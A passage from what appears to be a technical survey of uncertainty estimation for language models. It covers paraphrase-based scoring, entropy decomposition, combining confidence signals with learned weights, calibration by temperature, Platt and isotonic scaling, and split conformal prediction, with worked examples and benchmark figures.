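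Faulty rewordings can also make the uncertainty score look better than it is. For each of the nine combinations of model and dataset, the best rewording method had a higher AUROC than the model's token probabilities (0.847 against 0.741 for Mistral on ARC-Challenge). But accuracy fell in eight of the nine, and errors caused by garbled rewordings may be easy to detect because the answers vary widely. Token probabilities had the better Brier score, which also reflects the lost accuracy, in seven of the nine. Using rewordings only to score the original answer, instead of choosing a new one by majority, avoids the loss of accuracy.

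### Weighting answers by how close the rewording is

*SPUQ* scores the original answer and gives less weight to rewordings that stray from the original question:

1. Ask a language model for k paraphrases of the question in a single call, or apply another alteration.
2. Collect one answer to the original question, x₀, and one to each altered version, xᵢ. The method can also raise the sampling temperature.
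3. Compute the similarity s(y₀, yᵢ) between the original answer and each of the others, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Average these similarities, using the similarity of each altered question to the original as its weight wᵢ:

confidence = Σ wᵢ s(y₀, yᵢ) / Σ wᵢ.

Suppose the original Normandy question produces France, and four rewordings produce France, France, Denmark and Norway. The rewordings' similarities to the original question are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, respectively. Weighting by similarity gives France a score of (0.9 + 0.9)/3.0 = 0.60, compared with 0.50 under equal weights. The fourth rewording, "Which country did the Normans' ancestors come from?", should count for less because it asks a different question, to which Norway is a reasonable answer.

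The weights offer little protection against small wording changes that alter a question's meaning. "In what region is Normandy located?" is very close to the original question, but "Western Europe" would be a good answer to it. General-purpose embeddings are particularly poor at detecting such changes, as Hoche and colleagues' tests on altered facts showed.

*SPUQ* also describes an alternative score, the average of the model's confidence in each answer. In the Jay-Z example, this average is 92%, because GPT-3 was confident in both Yes and No. Comparing the answers gives 50%, because two of the four paraphrases produced the original answer. The alternative did well in some tests, but it can miss the kind of error that rewording is meant to expose.

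The original experiments covered GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two versions of Google's PaLM 2 on four question-answering datasets. SPUQ cut ECE by 50% on average compared with the baselines, and on a summarization task it reduced GPT-3's ECE from 0.393 with ordinary sampling to 0.214. Paraphrasing was the best prompt alteration in more than half of cases, and the benefit levelled off at about five altered prompts. Not all of the improvement came from rewording, because raising the temperature also lowered ECE. The researchers tuned the temperature for SPUQ on 30 labelled questions, but for ordinary sampling they tuned only the similarity measure.

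### Splitting the entropy

With several answers to each wording, one can separate the effect of the wording from the variation that remains when the wording is fixed. Let W be a wording chosen at random and Y the meaning of the answer. The overall distribution p(y) averages the distributions p(y|w) for the individual wordings. The mutual information between wording and answer measures how much knowing the wording helps to predict the answer:

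I(Y;W) = Σ p(w) Σ p(y|w) ln[p(y|w)/p(y)].

Writing the logarithm as ln p(y|w) − ln p(y) splits this into two sums. The sum with ln p(y|w) is minus the average entropy within each wording, written H(Y|W). In the other sum, averaging p(y|w) over wordings gives p(y), so the result is the total entropy H(Y). Therefore

H(Y) = H(Y|W) + I(Y;W).

Two cases with the same total show the difference:

| Case | Answers to wording 1 | Answers to wording 2 | Total entropy | Within wordings | Mutual information |
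|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording decides | Always France | Always Denmark | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Wording is irrelevant | Half France, half Denmark | Half France, half Denmark | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

When the wording alone determines the answer, repeating either question always gives the same answer, so ordinary sampling misses all of the uncertainty. It captures all of the uncertainty when the wording has no effect. The Jay-Z example is closer to the first case. Assuming GPT-3 gave all the remaining probability to the opposite answer, the total entropy over the five wordings is 0.67 nats, of which 0.26 is within wordings and 0.41 is mutual information between the wording and the answer.

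This split requires more than one answer per wording, or access to token probabilities. Suppose five wordings receive one answer each: France three times, Denmark once and Norway once. The total entropy is 0.95 nats. A single answer has no spread, so the calculation attributes all 0.95 to the wording, even if five samples from one wording would have varied just as much. SPUQ takes one answer per wording, so its score cannot separate the effect of rewording from the variation between samples.

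Even with several answers per wording, chance differences between wordings inflate the mutual information. When the wording has no effect, the excess is roughly (a − 1)(b − 1)/(2n), where a is the number of wordings, b is the number of possible answers and n is the total number of answers generated. For five wordings with five answers each and three possible answers, this is 0.16 nats. A small positive value is therefore weak evidence that the wording matters.

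### Adding clarifications

*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same split to detect ambiguous questions, such as "Who is the president of this country?" A language model writes possible clarifications, such as "This country refers to the US", and adds each one to the question. The model under test then answers each clarified version ten times at temperature 0.5. Another prompt is used to group answers with the same meaning, and each group's share of the answers estimates p(y|w).

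If the clarifications lead to different answers, the mutual information is high. Hou and colleagues use it to measure ambiguity, and they attribute most of the entropy that remains after clarification to the model's lack of knowledge. A clear question should need no clarification, so its mutual information should be near zero.

They tested this on 200 questions from AmbigQA, whose annotators marked which questions are ambiguous. With clarifications from GPT-4, the mutual information identified ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy. With the dataset's own clarifications it reached 0.898, so finding the right clarifications is a large part of the difficulty. On a set of deliberately ambiguous instructions, the AUROC was 0.813 with generated clarifications and 0.967 with the dataset's own.

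The measure reflects more than ambiguity. With GPT-4's clarifications, questions marked as unambiguous still averaged 0.28, compared with 0.67 for ambiguous ones. The annotators may have missed some ambiguity, but unnecessary clarifications and chance variation among ten answers could also have raised the score.

### Ignorance or ambiguity

Researchers call uncertainty epistemic if it comes from missing knowledge and aleatoric if it comes from randomness or ambiguity that more knowledge would not remove. *SPUQ* and *Inv-Entropy* treat sensitivity to the wording as epistemic and variation among repeated samples as aleatoric. Hou and colleagues do the opposite. In their account, ambiguity explains why answers differ between clarified versions of a question, and missing knowledge explains why they vary within one version.

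The algebra doesn't resolve this, because the equation holds whatever W stands for. Liang and colleagues give the standard Bayesian version, in which W is the model's parameters. If several models trained on the same data give different answers, the data did not determine the answer, so the mutual information is epistemic. Hou and colleagues point out that their method has almost the same form with the two labels swapped. They also acknowledge that calling the remaining entropy epistemic departs from the traditional definition and assumes that the question's ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty.

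The meaning of the mutual information depends on whether the alteration should change the answer. Paraphrasing a clear question should not change it, nor should back-translation, reordering, repetition, dummy tokens or a slightly different system message. If the answer changes anyway, the model is at fault, which fits SPUQ's interpretation. A clarification, however, can change the right answer. Normandy is also a city in Missouri, so adding "the city in Missouri" to a question about which country Normandy is in should change the answer from France to the United States. Even a model that knew everything would answer differently depending on the clarification, which fits Hou and colleagues' interpretation.

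Expansions fall between these cases because they add details. An ordinary paraphrase can also resolve an ambiguity by accident. Hou and colleagues mention a question about the lowest number on the FM dial, whose answer depends on the country. If one paraphrase says "American radio" and another does not, different answers may both be right.

Even when the model is at fault, the cause may not be ignorance. The SQuAD passage states that Normandy is in France, so a model that answers Denmark after a reordering had the information and failed to use it. SPUQ's experiments test only whether the resulting scores match accuracy, not whether sensitivity measures missing knowledge.

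*The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the two categories too crude for tracing a language model's uncertainty to its sources. Liang and colleagues explain that the boundary between them depends on what information is available. For example, two classes that overlap on one measured feature may be separable with a second. The uncertainty about "this country" is likewise irreducible for a system that must answer immediately, but not for one that can ask the user. For predicting match labels, the category matters less than whether the score is higher for right answers. The category matters more for deciding what to do next, because asking a clarifying question helps with ambiguity, while consulting a reference source helps with missing knowledge.

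### Inferring the question from the answer

*Inv-Entropy* reverses the usual calculation and asks which wordings could have produced a given answer. Its creators' reason is that quite different prompts often lead to similar answers, so the range of questions behind an answer may be more informative than the range of answers to a question. The method works as follows:

1. Write nine paraphrases, which makes ten wordings with the original, and collect several answers to each.
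2. Pick one answer per wording at random. Compute the similarity between every pair of wordings and between every pair of answers.
3. Divide each row of the two similarity tables by its total, so that every row adds up to 1. The results, Pₓ for wordings and P_y for answers, give the probabilities of moving from one item to a similar one.
4. Multiply P_y by Pₓ. Entry (i, i) of the product, qᵢ, is the probability of starting at answer i, moving to a similar answer, and then moving from its wording back to wording i.
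5. Compute −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ, repeat with new random picks of answers, and average the results.

Suppose five wordings each have a similarity of 0.8 to the others, and answers are either identical (1) or completely different (0). If all five answers are France, the score is 1.61. With three France answers, one Denmark and one Norway, it is 1.66, and with five different answers it is 1.71. The differences are small, but the score correctly rises as the answers disagree more.

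However, if the wordings all have a similarity of exactly 1, every entry of Pₓ is 0.2 and the score is 1.61 whatever the answers are. The method therefore needs wordings that differ measurably, whereas perfect paraphrases would be ideal for most other methods. This may help explain why it did better with more aggressive rewording, which repeatedly swaps or deletes keywords and recombines the resulting sentences. Some swaps replace a word with a broader or narrower term, which could easily change "country" to "region".

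In the original tests on GPT-3.5, Inv-Entropy had an AUROC of 0.788 on TriviaQA and 0.780 on MMLU, with error margins of about 0.05. The ordinary direction, from question to answer, gave 0.786 and 0.710, so reversing it helped on MMLU but made almost no difference on TriviaQA. Taking only one answer per wording gave 0.743 and 0.604.

### Performance and cost

Wang and Zhang compared SPUQ and Inv-Entropy with nine methods that repeat the original question. The two rewording methods used the original question and four rewordings, while the others used five samples. SPUQ had the highest AUROC in three of the twelve combinations of model and open-ended dataset. Its average AUROC of 0.776 ranked sixth of the eleven methods but was within 0.01 of the best. Inv-Entropy ranked last, which may be partly because it used half as many wordings as in its original tests.

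The averages hide a difference between datasets, so the table shows the mean AUROC over the four models for each dataset. The method in the "Embeddings, no rewording" column compares answers by their embeddings, as SPUQ does, but does not reword the question.

| Dataset | SPUQ | Inv-Entropy | Embeddings, no rewording | Best method without rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.803 | 0.799 | 0.766 | 0.787 |
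| HotpotQA | 0.796 | 0.762 | 0.773 | 0.803 |
| CoQA | 0.728 | 0.706 | 0.757 | 0.763 |

The two rewording methods were the best of the eleven on TriviaQA and the worst on CoQA. A plausible but untested explanation is that TriviaQA questions are fairly easy to paraphrase because they stand alone. CoQA questions belong to a conversation, and a short follow-up such as "Where did he go?" can easily lose its connection to what came before when reworded. This suggests comparing rewording with ordinary sampling on the kind of question a system will receive.

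In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked three model judges, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.8 Max and GLM 5.3, whether responses met individual criteria, using six versions of the judging prompt at temperature 0. To compare two responses, they gave less weight to criteria on which the six verdicts disagreed. Their full method, which also calibrated the weights on labelled examples, chose the response people preferred more often than uncalibrated weights from repeated sampling did, in all 15 combinations of judge and benchmark. A simpler method that used the six verdicts without calibration beat repeated sampling in only five combinations, tied in three and lost in seven.

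Pan and colleagues checked the six prompts by hand once and could then reuse them for every response, which is more practical than paraphrasing users' questions, where the paraphrases need a new check each time. Most of the benefit came from the first few versions of the prompt. They acknowledge that the method doesn't separate the judge's uncertainty from ambiguity in the criterion.

Rewording a question takes more computation than repeating it. With five paraphrases, SPUQ needs one call to write them and six to answer, not counting any check on their meaning. Clarification ensembling needs ten answers per clarification, so five clarifications require 50 answers, plus calls to write the clarifications and group the answers. Inv-Entropy needs 50 answers if each of its ten wordings receives five. Generating the answers in parallel reduces the delay but not the amount of computation. Altering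 a long context adds more computation, because the model has to process each version separately, whereas repeated samples can share the processing of one prompt.

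## Combining the signals into one probability

Suppose the answer "France" has three scores: the model's own estimate is 0.8, the share of samples that agree is 0.6, and the share of rewordings that give the same answer is 0.4. These signals can fail on different questions, so a combination may predict the match label better than any one of them. A fixed formula can combine them without labelled answers, while a learned combination uses past answers and their match labels to set how much each signal counts.

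### Fixed formulas

BSDetector averages agreement with self-reflection. After answering, the model judges its answer to be correct, incorrect or "not sure", which count as 1, 0 and 0.5:

score = 0.7 × agreement + 0.3 × self-reflection.

With agreement of 0.6, the answer "France" scores 0.72 if the model judges it correct and 0.57 if it is not sure. Self-reflection can change the score by at most 0.3, so an error that every sample repeats still gets a high score. If a model always names "The Gangster" as Matthau's first film and then judges that answer incorrect, the answer scores 0.70.

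CoCoA instead multiplies an uncertainty computed from the answer's token probabilities by the answer's average dissimilarity to the samples. *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) presents a Python package for scoring answers that includes CoCoA, which works only with models that expose token probabilities. If the uncertainty is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, France scores (−ln 0.6) × 0.4 = 0.20 and Denmark scores (−ln 0.2) × 0.8 = 1.29, where lower is better. The product is zero whenever either factor is zero, so an answer that every sample repeats gets the lowest possible uncertainty, even if its token probabilities are low.

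DiNCo corrects the model's written confidence before combining it with agreement. In the earlier TopK example, the model gave France 0.90 and Denmark 0.25, which add up to 1.15. DiNCo divides 0.90 by this total to get 0.78, then averages the result with the agreement of 0.6 to get 0.69. An NLI model reduces the weight of alternatives that repeat one another or don't contradict the main answer, as "Europe" doesn't contradict "France". The divisor is never less than 1, so the division can lower the written confidence but not raise it.

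SteerConf asks the question several times, with instructions that range from very cautious to very confident, and collects an answer and a written confidence each time. It then multiplies three numbers:

- the average confidence, μ;
- the consistency of the confidence figures, 1/(1 + σ/μ), where σ is their standard deviation;
- the share of prompts that produced the most common answer.

Suppose five prompts produce confidences of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and three of the answers are France. The average confidence is 0.8, the consistency is 0.85 and the share is 0.6, so the score is their product, 0.41. If all five answers were France, the score would still be 0.68, because the other two factors can only lower the average confidence.

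Wang and Zhang tested three of these formulas on the same twelve pairs of model and open-ended dataset used for the methods in earlier sections. The table also includes the best method based on agreement alone and two written formats averaged over five samples.

| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT (agreement only) | 0.783 | 0.151 |
| Several candidates (TopK), five samples | 0.820 | 0.119 |
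| Written distribution (VPD), five samples | 0.825 | 0.086 |
| BSDetector | 0.776 | 0.173 |
| DiNCo | 0.817 | 0.127 |
| SteerConf | 0.826 | 0.162 |

These averages give little reason to prefer the more complicated formulas, although Wang and Zhang conclude that hybrid methods perform well. BSDetector did slightly worse than SelfCheckGPT, which does not use self-reflection. DiNCo, which they implemented with a prompt similar to TopK, did no better than averaging TopK over five samples, though that average may itself partly measure agreement.

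SteerConf's narrow lead in AUROC did not hold for every model. Averaged over the three datasets, it beat the written distribution by about 0.02 for each of the two Qwen models and lost to it by 0.01 to 0.02 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. Its calibration varied even more between models. GPT-5-mini answered 96.4% of the CoQA questions correctly under SteerConf, but the ECE was 0.44, which implies an average score of about 0.52 if the scores were too low throughout. Without GPT-5-mini, SteerConf's average ECE would be about 0.11 instead of 0.16.

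On the multiple-choice questions of TruthfulQA, SteerConf's AUROC was only 0.765. UF Calibration, a formula designed for multiple choice, reached 0.856. It multiplies 1 minus the uncertainty about the question by the "fidelity" of an option, which measures how firmly the model sticks to that option when the phrase "all other options are wrong" replaces its text. But TopK with five samples reached 0.848, so UF Calibration's gain was again small.

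The evidence suggests that each signal's weight should vary with the task and dataset, whereas a fixed formula keeps it constant. *The Origins of Stochasticity* compared 21 methods on trivia, mathematics and programming, and found that their effectiveness depended on the type of task and on whether the model reasoned before answering. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) found that the ranking of individual scores varied considerably between datasets.

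### Learning the weights

Bouchard and Chauhan combine the scores in a weighted average with adjustable weights, which typically did better than the individual scores. To adjust the weights, the user supplies questions with reference answers. Their software then collects the model's answers, grades them and searches for the weights that maximize a chosen measure, such as AUROC. Every score must first be on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning more confidence. They convert semantic entropy, for example, by dividing it by its maximum and subtracting the result from 1. The Normandy entropy of 0.95 becomes 1 − 0.95/1.61 = 0.41.

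Unless the user supplies a marking function, the package has the model under test grade its own answers against the references. The default combination also includes the model's judgement of its own answers. Santilli and colleagues warn that this kind of overlap can make a score look better than it is. Also, weights that maximize AUROC give a good ranking but not necessarily a probability.

Logistic regression learns the weights and produces a probability. It adds up the weighted signals and an intercept to get z, the logarithm of the odds of a match, and converts z into a probability. With illustrative weights of 1.5 for self-evaluation, 3 for agreement and 1 for the share of rewordings that keep the answer, and an intercept of −2.5, France gets

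z = −2.5 + 1.5 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.9

probability = 1/(1 + e^(−0.9)) = 0.71.

If agreement rose from 0.6 to 0.8, z would rise to 1.5 and the probability to 0.82. Denmark, with a self-evaluation of 0.25 and a share of 0.2 for each of the other two signals, gets a z of −1.325 and a probability of 0.21.

Training sets the weights and intercept to minimize the total loss over the labelled answers. For a predicted probability p, the loss is −ln p if the answer matches and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. At 0.71, France has a loss of 0.34 if it matches and 1.24 if it does not. The loss for an answer that does not match rises with p, so confident errors add more to the total.

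Minimizing this loss also gives some calibration automatically. The derivative of the loss with respect to the intercept is the sum of p minus the label over all training answers. If training puts no penalty on the intercept, this sum is zero at the minimum, so the average predicted probability equals the accuracy on the training data. The probabilities can still be too high in one range and too low in another, because the model assumes that each signal adds a fixed amount to z regardless of the other signals.

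A random forest does not make this assumption. It averages many decision trees, each of which splits the answers by thresholds such as "agreement above 0.8", so it can learn that self-evaluation matters only when agreement is high. However, it usually needs more labelled answers.

### Which signals predict a match

In an early study of this kind, Pedapati and colleagues tested Llama 2 13B, Flan-UL2, Mistral 7B and GPT-4 on four question-answering datasets. For each question they collected five answers to the original prompt and five to each of the four kinds of altered prompt described earlier: back-translated, reordered, with repeated sentences and without stopwords. They computed the number of different meanings and the average ROUGE similarity within each group of five, which gave ten features. An eleventh feature split a long answer in two and measured whether the parts contradicted each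 other. It could hardly matter for question answering, because most of the prompts asked for fewer than five words.

For each combination of model and dataset, they trained a logistic regression on 1,000 labelled questions and tested it on the rest, typically 7,000 to 9,000. They compared it with six measures of agreement and an average of five written confidence figures. The table gives the feature with the largest coefficient and the range of AUROCs across the four models.

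| Dataset | Best single score | Regression | Leading feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.76–0.94 | 0.81–0.96 | Similarity of repeated samples |
| CoQA | 0.78–0.91 | 0.81–0.95 | Similarity of repeated samples |
| SQuAD | 0.70–0.86 | 0.80–0.91 | Similarity after reordering sentences |
| Natural Questions | 0.75–0.90 | 0.83–0.93 | Similarity after back-translation |

The regression beat the best single score in all sixteen combinations, by 0.07 on average. Its ECE was between 0.01 and 0.06. It did less well on summaries. It gained 0.02 to 0.04 on those written by the summarization model Pegasus. On those written by BART, another summarization model, its AUROC was 0.57, which was lower than lexical similarity's.

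On each dataset, the leading feature was the same for all four models, except that the number of meanings after stopword removal came first for Flan-UL2 on Natural Questions. Pedapati and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to the order of a passage signals error on SQuAD, whereas the wording of the question matters more when there is no passage. This fits SQuAD and Natural Questions, but plain resampling led on both CoQA, which has passages, and TriviaQA, which has none.

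Because the important features were similar across models, Pedapati and colleagues also applied each regression to the answers of the other three models. Over the 48 transfers on question answering, AUROC was 0.02 lower on average than with a regression trained on the target model, and 0.08 lower at worst. A team that switches models could therefore keep its old regression as a starting point. But Pedapati and colleagues measured only ranking after the transfer, not calibration. A more accurate model may need a higher intercept, and a wrong intercept doesn't affect AUROC because it doesn't change the order of the answers. They also did not test transfers between datasets.

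The labels are a weakness of this study. An answer counted as a match if its ROUGE score against the reference was above 0.3, and the leading features also use ROUGE. If an answer's length or phrasing affects both, the regression can learn to predict labelling errors, which would inflate its AUROC. Asking for very short answers limits this problem. Pedapati and colleagues got similar results when they relabelled the summaries with GPT-4 as the judge, but they did not repeat this check on the question-answering datasets.

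### Using the record on similar questions

Past answers can do more than set the weights. If a model has often been wrong about similar questions, that is a reason to doubt its next answer. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, turn this into features:

1. Divide the labelled questions into a training set and a reference set. They chose a varied reference set, though this was only slightly better than a random one.
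2. Use an embedding model to find the 20 questions in the reference set that are most similar to the new question.
3. Record the match labels of those 20 questions, their similarities to the new question, and the mean and standard deviation of each list. This gives 44 features.
4. Add the model's written confidence and, optionally, four agreement scores computed from 20 samples: semantic entropy, degree, the sum of eigenvalues and kernel language entropy.
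5. Train a logistic regression and a random forest to predict the match label, and use whichever has the higher AUROC.

For Normandy, the neighbours might be questions about the location of Bavaria or Tuscany. If the model matched the reference on 18 of the 20, the average label is 0.9. Xiao and colleagues put similar past questions into a prompt for another language model, but the classifier here uses only numbers, so it requires almost no computation beyond generating the answers.

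Mbacke and colleagues tested three sizes of GPT-4.1 on four datasets. CommonsenseQA and SciQ, a set of science exam questions, are multiple-choice, while Natural Questions and SimpleQA are open-ended. These are the AUROCs for the largest GPT-4.1, averaged over five random splits of the data:

| Dataset | Written confidence | Best agreement score | Learned, without samples | Learned, with 20 samples |
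|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.743 | 0.645 | 0.747 | 0.770 |
| Natural Questions | 0.715 | 0.709 | 0.735 | 0.774 |
| SciQ | 0.895 | 0.653 | 0.894 | 0.911 |
| SimpleQA | 0.632 | 0.769 | 0.667 | 0.782 |

Self-evaluation was far better than agreement on SciQ and far worse on SimpleQA. This may be because a model choosing among SciQ's four options often repeats its choice even when it is wrong, which makes agreement uninformative. SimpleQA questions are about obscure facts, so a model that is guessing can give a different answer each time while its self-evaluation stays high. The type of question doesn't explain everything, because agreement was also the better signal for the smallest GPT-4.1 model on CommonsenseQA, which is multiple choice (0.693 against 0.626).

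The learned combination had the highest AUROC for eleven of the twelve pairs of model and dataset, and was 0.004 behind for the other. Its average gain over the better signal was 0.03, and its largest was 0.074, for the smallest model on SciQ.

Some of the smaller gains may not be real. For the largest GPT-4.1 model on SimpleQA, each classifier's AUROC had a standard deviation of about 0.02 across splits, which is larger than the gain of 0.013. The reported figures also come from the better of the two classifiers, which can exaggerate the result. For Llama 4 Maverick on SciQ, the learned combination's reported AUROC is 0.857, just above the 0.853 of written confidence. But neither classifier beat written confidence by itself. The random forest averaged 0.842 and the logistic regression 0.817.

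Without samples, the method needs only one generated answer, and adding the 20 neighbours to written confidence raised AUROC by 0.015 on average over the three GPT-4.1 models. Including the agreement scores raised it by another 0.057, and by 0.09 to 0.14 on SimpleQA, so most of the improvement over written confidence came from sampling. Mbacke and colleagues did not report a version with the samples but without the neighbours, so it is unclear how much the neighbours add once agreement scores are available.

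More features did not always help. Mbacke and colleagues saw no consistent improvement from adding the question's embedding, and Pedapati and colleagues saw little or no improvement from adding the prompt's tokens. Both additions give the classifier hundreds of extra inputs, so it can easily fit accidental patterns when training data is limited. APRICOT, an earlier method that trains a network on the text of the question and answer, had AUROCs close to 0.5 in Mbacke and colleagues' tests. They ran it with its default settings and acknowledge that tuning would probably have improved it, so this result is weak evidence against the method.

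### Correcting the probabilities

A simple function fitted to labelled answers can convert a badly calibrated score into a better probability. The three usual methods differ in how flexible that function is.

Temperature scaling converts the score p into log-odds, s = ln[p/(1 − p)], divides s by a constant τ, and converts the result back into a probability. A τ above 1 moves every score towards 0.5, which reduces overconfidence. Mbacke and colleagues chose the τ that gave the lowest ECE.

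Platt scaling replaces s with a × s + b, where a and b are fitted. It is a logistic regression with a single feature, so a learned combination of signals already includes this kind of correction.

Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy does not fall as the score rises. It fits a step function, merging neighbouring groups of answers wherever their accuracies are in the wrong order. For example, if three equal-sized groups, ordered from lowest to highest score, have accuracies of 0.30, 0.64 and 0.60, the method merges the last two and gives both 0.62. It can fit curves that the other methods can't, but it needs more labels, because a step based on only a few answers is unreliable.

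In the following example, a model's stated confidence is 0.95 for half of its answers and 0.80 for the rest. Each value forms one bin for computing ECE.

| | Actual accuracy | Stated | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Second half | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| ECE | | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
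| AUROC | | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Temperature scaling preserves the order of the scores, and so does Platt scaling if a is positive, so neither changes the AUROC. Isotonic regression can create ties, as with the two merged groups above, so it may change the AUROC slightly.

The same thing happened with GPT-4.1's written confidence on Natural Questions. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 0.322 to 0.016 but could not change the AUROC of 0.715. The learned combination had a slightly higher ECE, 0.029, and an AUROC of 0.774. Rescaling was enough to make the stated confidence match the accuracy on average, but ranking the answers better required more information about each one.

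The example also shows the main limit of temperature scaling, which is that it can't move a score across 0.5. Dividing log-odds by a positive number never changes their sign, so no τ can turn 0.80 into 0.30. This may be why temperature scaling reduced GPT-4.1's ECE on SimpleQA only from 0.325 to 0.183. If the model's stated confidence was usually above 0.5 but less than half of its answers were correct, temperature scaling could lower those scores towards 0.5 but not below it.

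The learned combination achieved an ECE of 0.040 on SimpleQA, but some of that advantage may come from its intercept. Platt scaling also has an intercept and might have done nearly as well with written confidence alone, but Mbacke and colleagues did not test it. Over the twelve GPT-4.1 combinations, ECE averaged 0.151 for written confidence, 0.055 after temperature scaling and 0.023 for the learned combination. Temperature scaling was better in five of the twelve, so the difference in the averages comes mainly from a few cases where it failed.

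### Whether the comparisons are fair

The learned scores use match labels, while most of the scores they beat do not. For AUROC, the labels wouldn't help a single score through rescaling, since that keeps the order the same. But they would help the user decide which score to rely on. Averaging Mbacke and colleagues' results over the twelve combinations separates this benefit from that of combining signals:

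| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Agreement everywhere | 0.71 |
| Written confidence everywhere | 0.72 |
| Learned, without samples | 0.73 |
| The better of agreement and written confidence for each combination | 0.76 |
| Learned, with 20 samples | 0.79 |

Using labelled answers just to pick the better signal gives over half of the improvement from 0.72 to 0.79, and the classifier adds the remaining 0.03. The classifier is still worth training because it takes little extra work once the labels and samples exist, but a team with few labels could start by comparing single signals. Pedapati and colleagues found that cutting the training set from 1,000 questions to 250 lowered the regression's AUROC by at most 0.07 on question answering, and often by 0.03 or less.

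The number of generated answers can also make a comparison unfair. In Mbacke and colleagues' tests, written confidence needs one answer, while the full combination needs 21. They did not average the written confidence over several samples, although averaging greatly improved its AUROC in Wang and Zhang's benchmark. The classifier's benefit might be smaller against this stronger baseline.

When Pedapati and colleagues gave the single scores as many answers as the regression, the scores' AUROCs changed by no more than 0.01, so the regression's advantage didn't come just from generating more text. It could still have come from the labels rather than from the altered prompts. Training a regression only on repeated answers to the original prompt, with the same total number of answers, would show how much the alterations help.

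Finally, a large coefficient doesn't prove that a signal is important, because the size of a coefficient depends on the feature's scale. Among five answers, the number of different meanings runs from 1 to 5, while similarity runs from 0 to 1, so the same coefficient has a larger effect on the prediction when it multiplies the number of meanings. Pedapati and colleagues rank the features by the size of their coefficients but do not mention putting the features on a common scale first.

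Correlation between features also makes their weights unstable. Suppose a regression includes two agreement scores that are always equal. Weights of 3 and 0 give the same predictions as weights of 1.5 and 1.5, or of 5 and −2, so the choice between them depends on the details of the fitting method. Real agreement scores are not identical, but they are often similar enough that small changes in the data can shift weight from one to another. On SQuAD, no more than two of the features had coefficients above 0.0001 for any model. The others might be useless there, or they might repeat what the leading features measure.

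One feature's name is also misleading. The similarity of answers after sentence reordering was among the top four features on Natural Questions for all four models, but those questions have no passage and are normally a single sentence, so there is nothing to reorder. The feature probably measured how similar the answers are when the same prompt is resampled.

A better test of a signal's importance is to remove it, retrain the classifier and measure how much worse the predictions become. Correlated signals should also be removed together, because the classifier can use one in place of another. Mbacke and colleagues' version without samples removes all four agreement scores at once, so it is stronger evidence for the value of agreement than any ranking of coefficients.

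## Conformal sets of candidate answers

A combined score that was well calibrated on past questions is not guaranteed to be well calibrated on new ones. Conformal prediction provides a guarantee by returning a set of candidate answers instead of a single one. For the Normandy question, the set might be {France} or {France, Denmark}. If the user chooses an error level of 10%, on average at least 90% of the sets will contain the reference answer. This holds for any score, as long as the new questions come from the same source as the labelled ones.

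### Split conformal prediction

The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, needs a list of candidates, so multiple-choice questions are the simplest case. In *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing*, Campos, Farinhas and colleagues (2024) describe the steps:

1. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), which is higher the worse answer y fits question x. One minus a confidence score will do.
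2. Take n labelled questions that played no part in training, the calibration set, and compute the score of each question's reference answer.
3. Sort these n scores and take the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the error level and the brackets mean rounding up. This is the threshold.
4. For a new question, return every candidate whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration questions and an error level of 10%, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.75. The set for a new question then contains every option with a confidence of at least 0.25. If the confidences are 0.60 for France, 0.30 for Denmark and 0.10 for Norway, the set is {France, Denmark}.

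With eight or fewer calibration questions, the rank exceeds n, so the method must return every candidate. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) treats the split version as a special case of full conformal prediction. The full version needs no separate calibration set, but it refits the model for every candidate answer, which is far too slow for a language model.

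### The proof by ranks

The guarantee relies on exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the calibration questions and the new one does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so are questions drawn without replacement from a fixed pool, although these are not independent. The assumption applies to whole questions. Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conf-Gen* that neither the tokens within an answer nor the sampled answers to one question need to be exchangeable.

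The reference answer to the new question also has a score, although nobody can compute it yet. This score and the 99 calibration scores all come from applying the same fixed rule to exchangeable questions, so the new score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, with ties broken at random. It therefore has a 90% probability of being among the lowest 90.

If the reference answer's score is among the 90 smallest of the 100 scores, at most 89 calibration scores are below it. It therefore can't exceed the 90th smallest calibration score, and the set contains the reference answer. If it ranks 91st or higher and there are no ties, at least 90 calibration scores are below it, and the set omits the reference answer. Coverage, the probability that the set contains the reference answer, is therefore exactly 90%. For other values of n, rounding up the rank can raise coverage by at most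 1/(n + 1).

Ties can raise coverage further because the set includes every candidate whose score equals the threshold. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) bounds the excess coverage by the size of the largest tied group divided by n + 1. With five samples, output agreement produces many ties because an answer's share can take only six values, so the sets can be larger than necessary.

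The same rule can be written with p-values. A candidate's p-value is (k + 1)/(n + 1), where k is the number of calibration scores at least as high as its own, and the set contains the candidates with p-values above α. With 99 calibration questions, a candidate stays in the set if at least ten of the calibration answers fitted their questions at least as badly.

### What the guarantee promises

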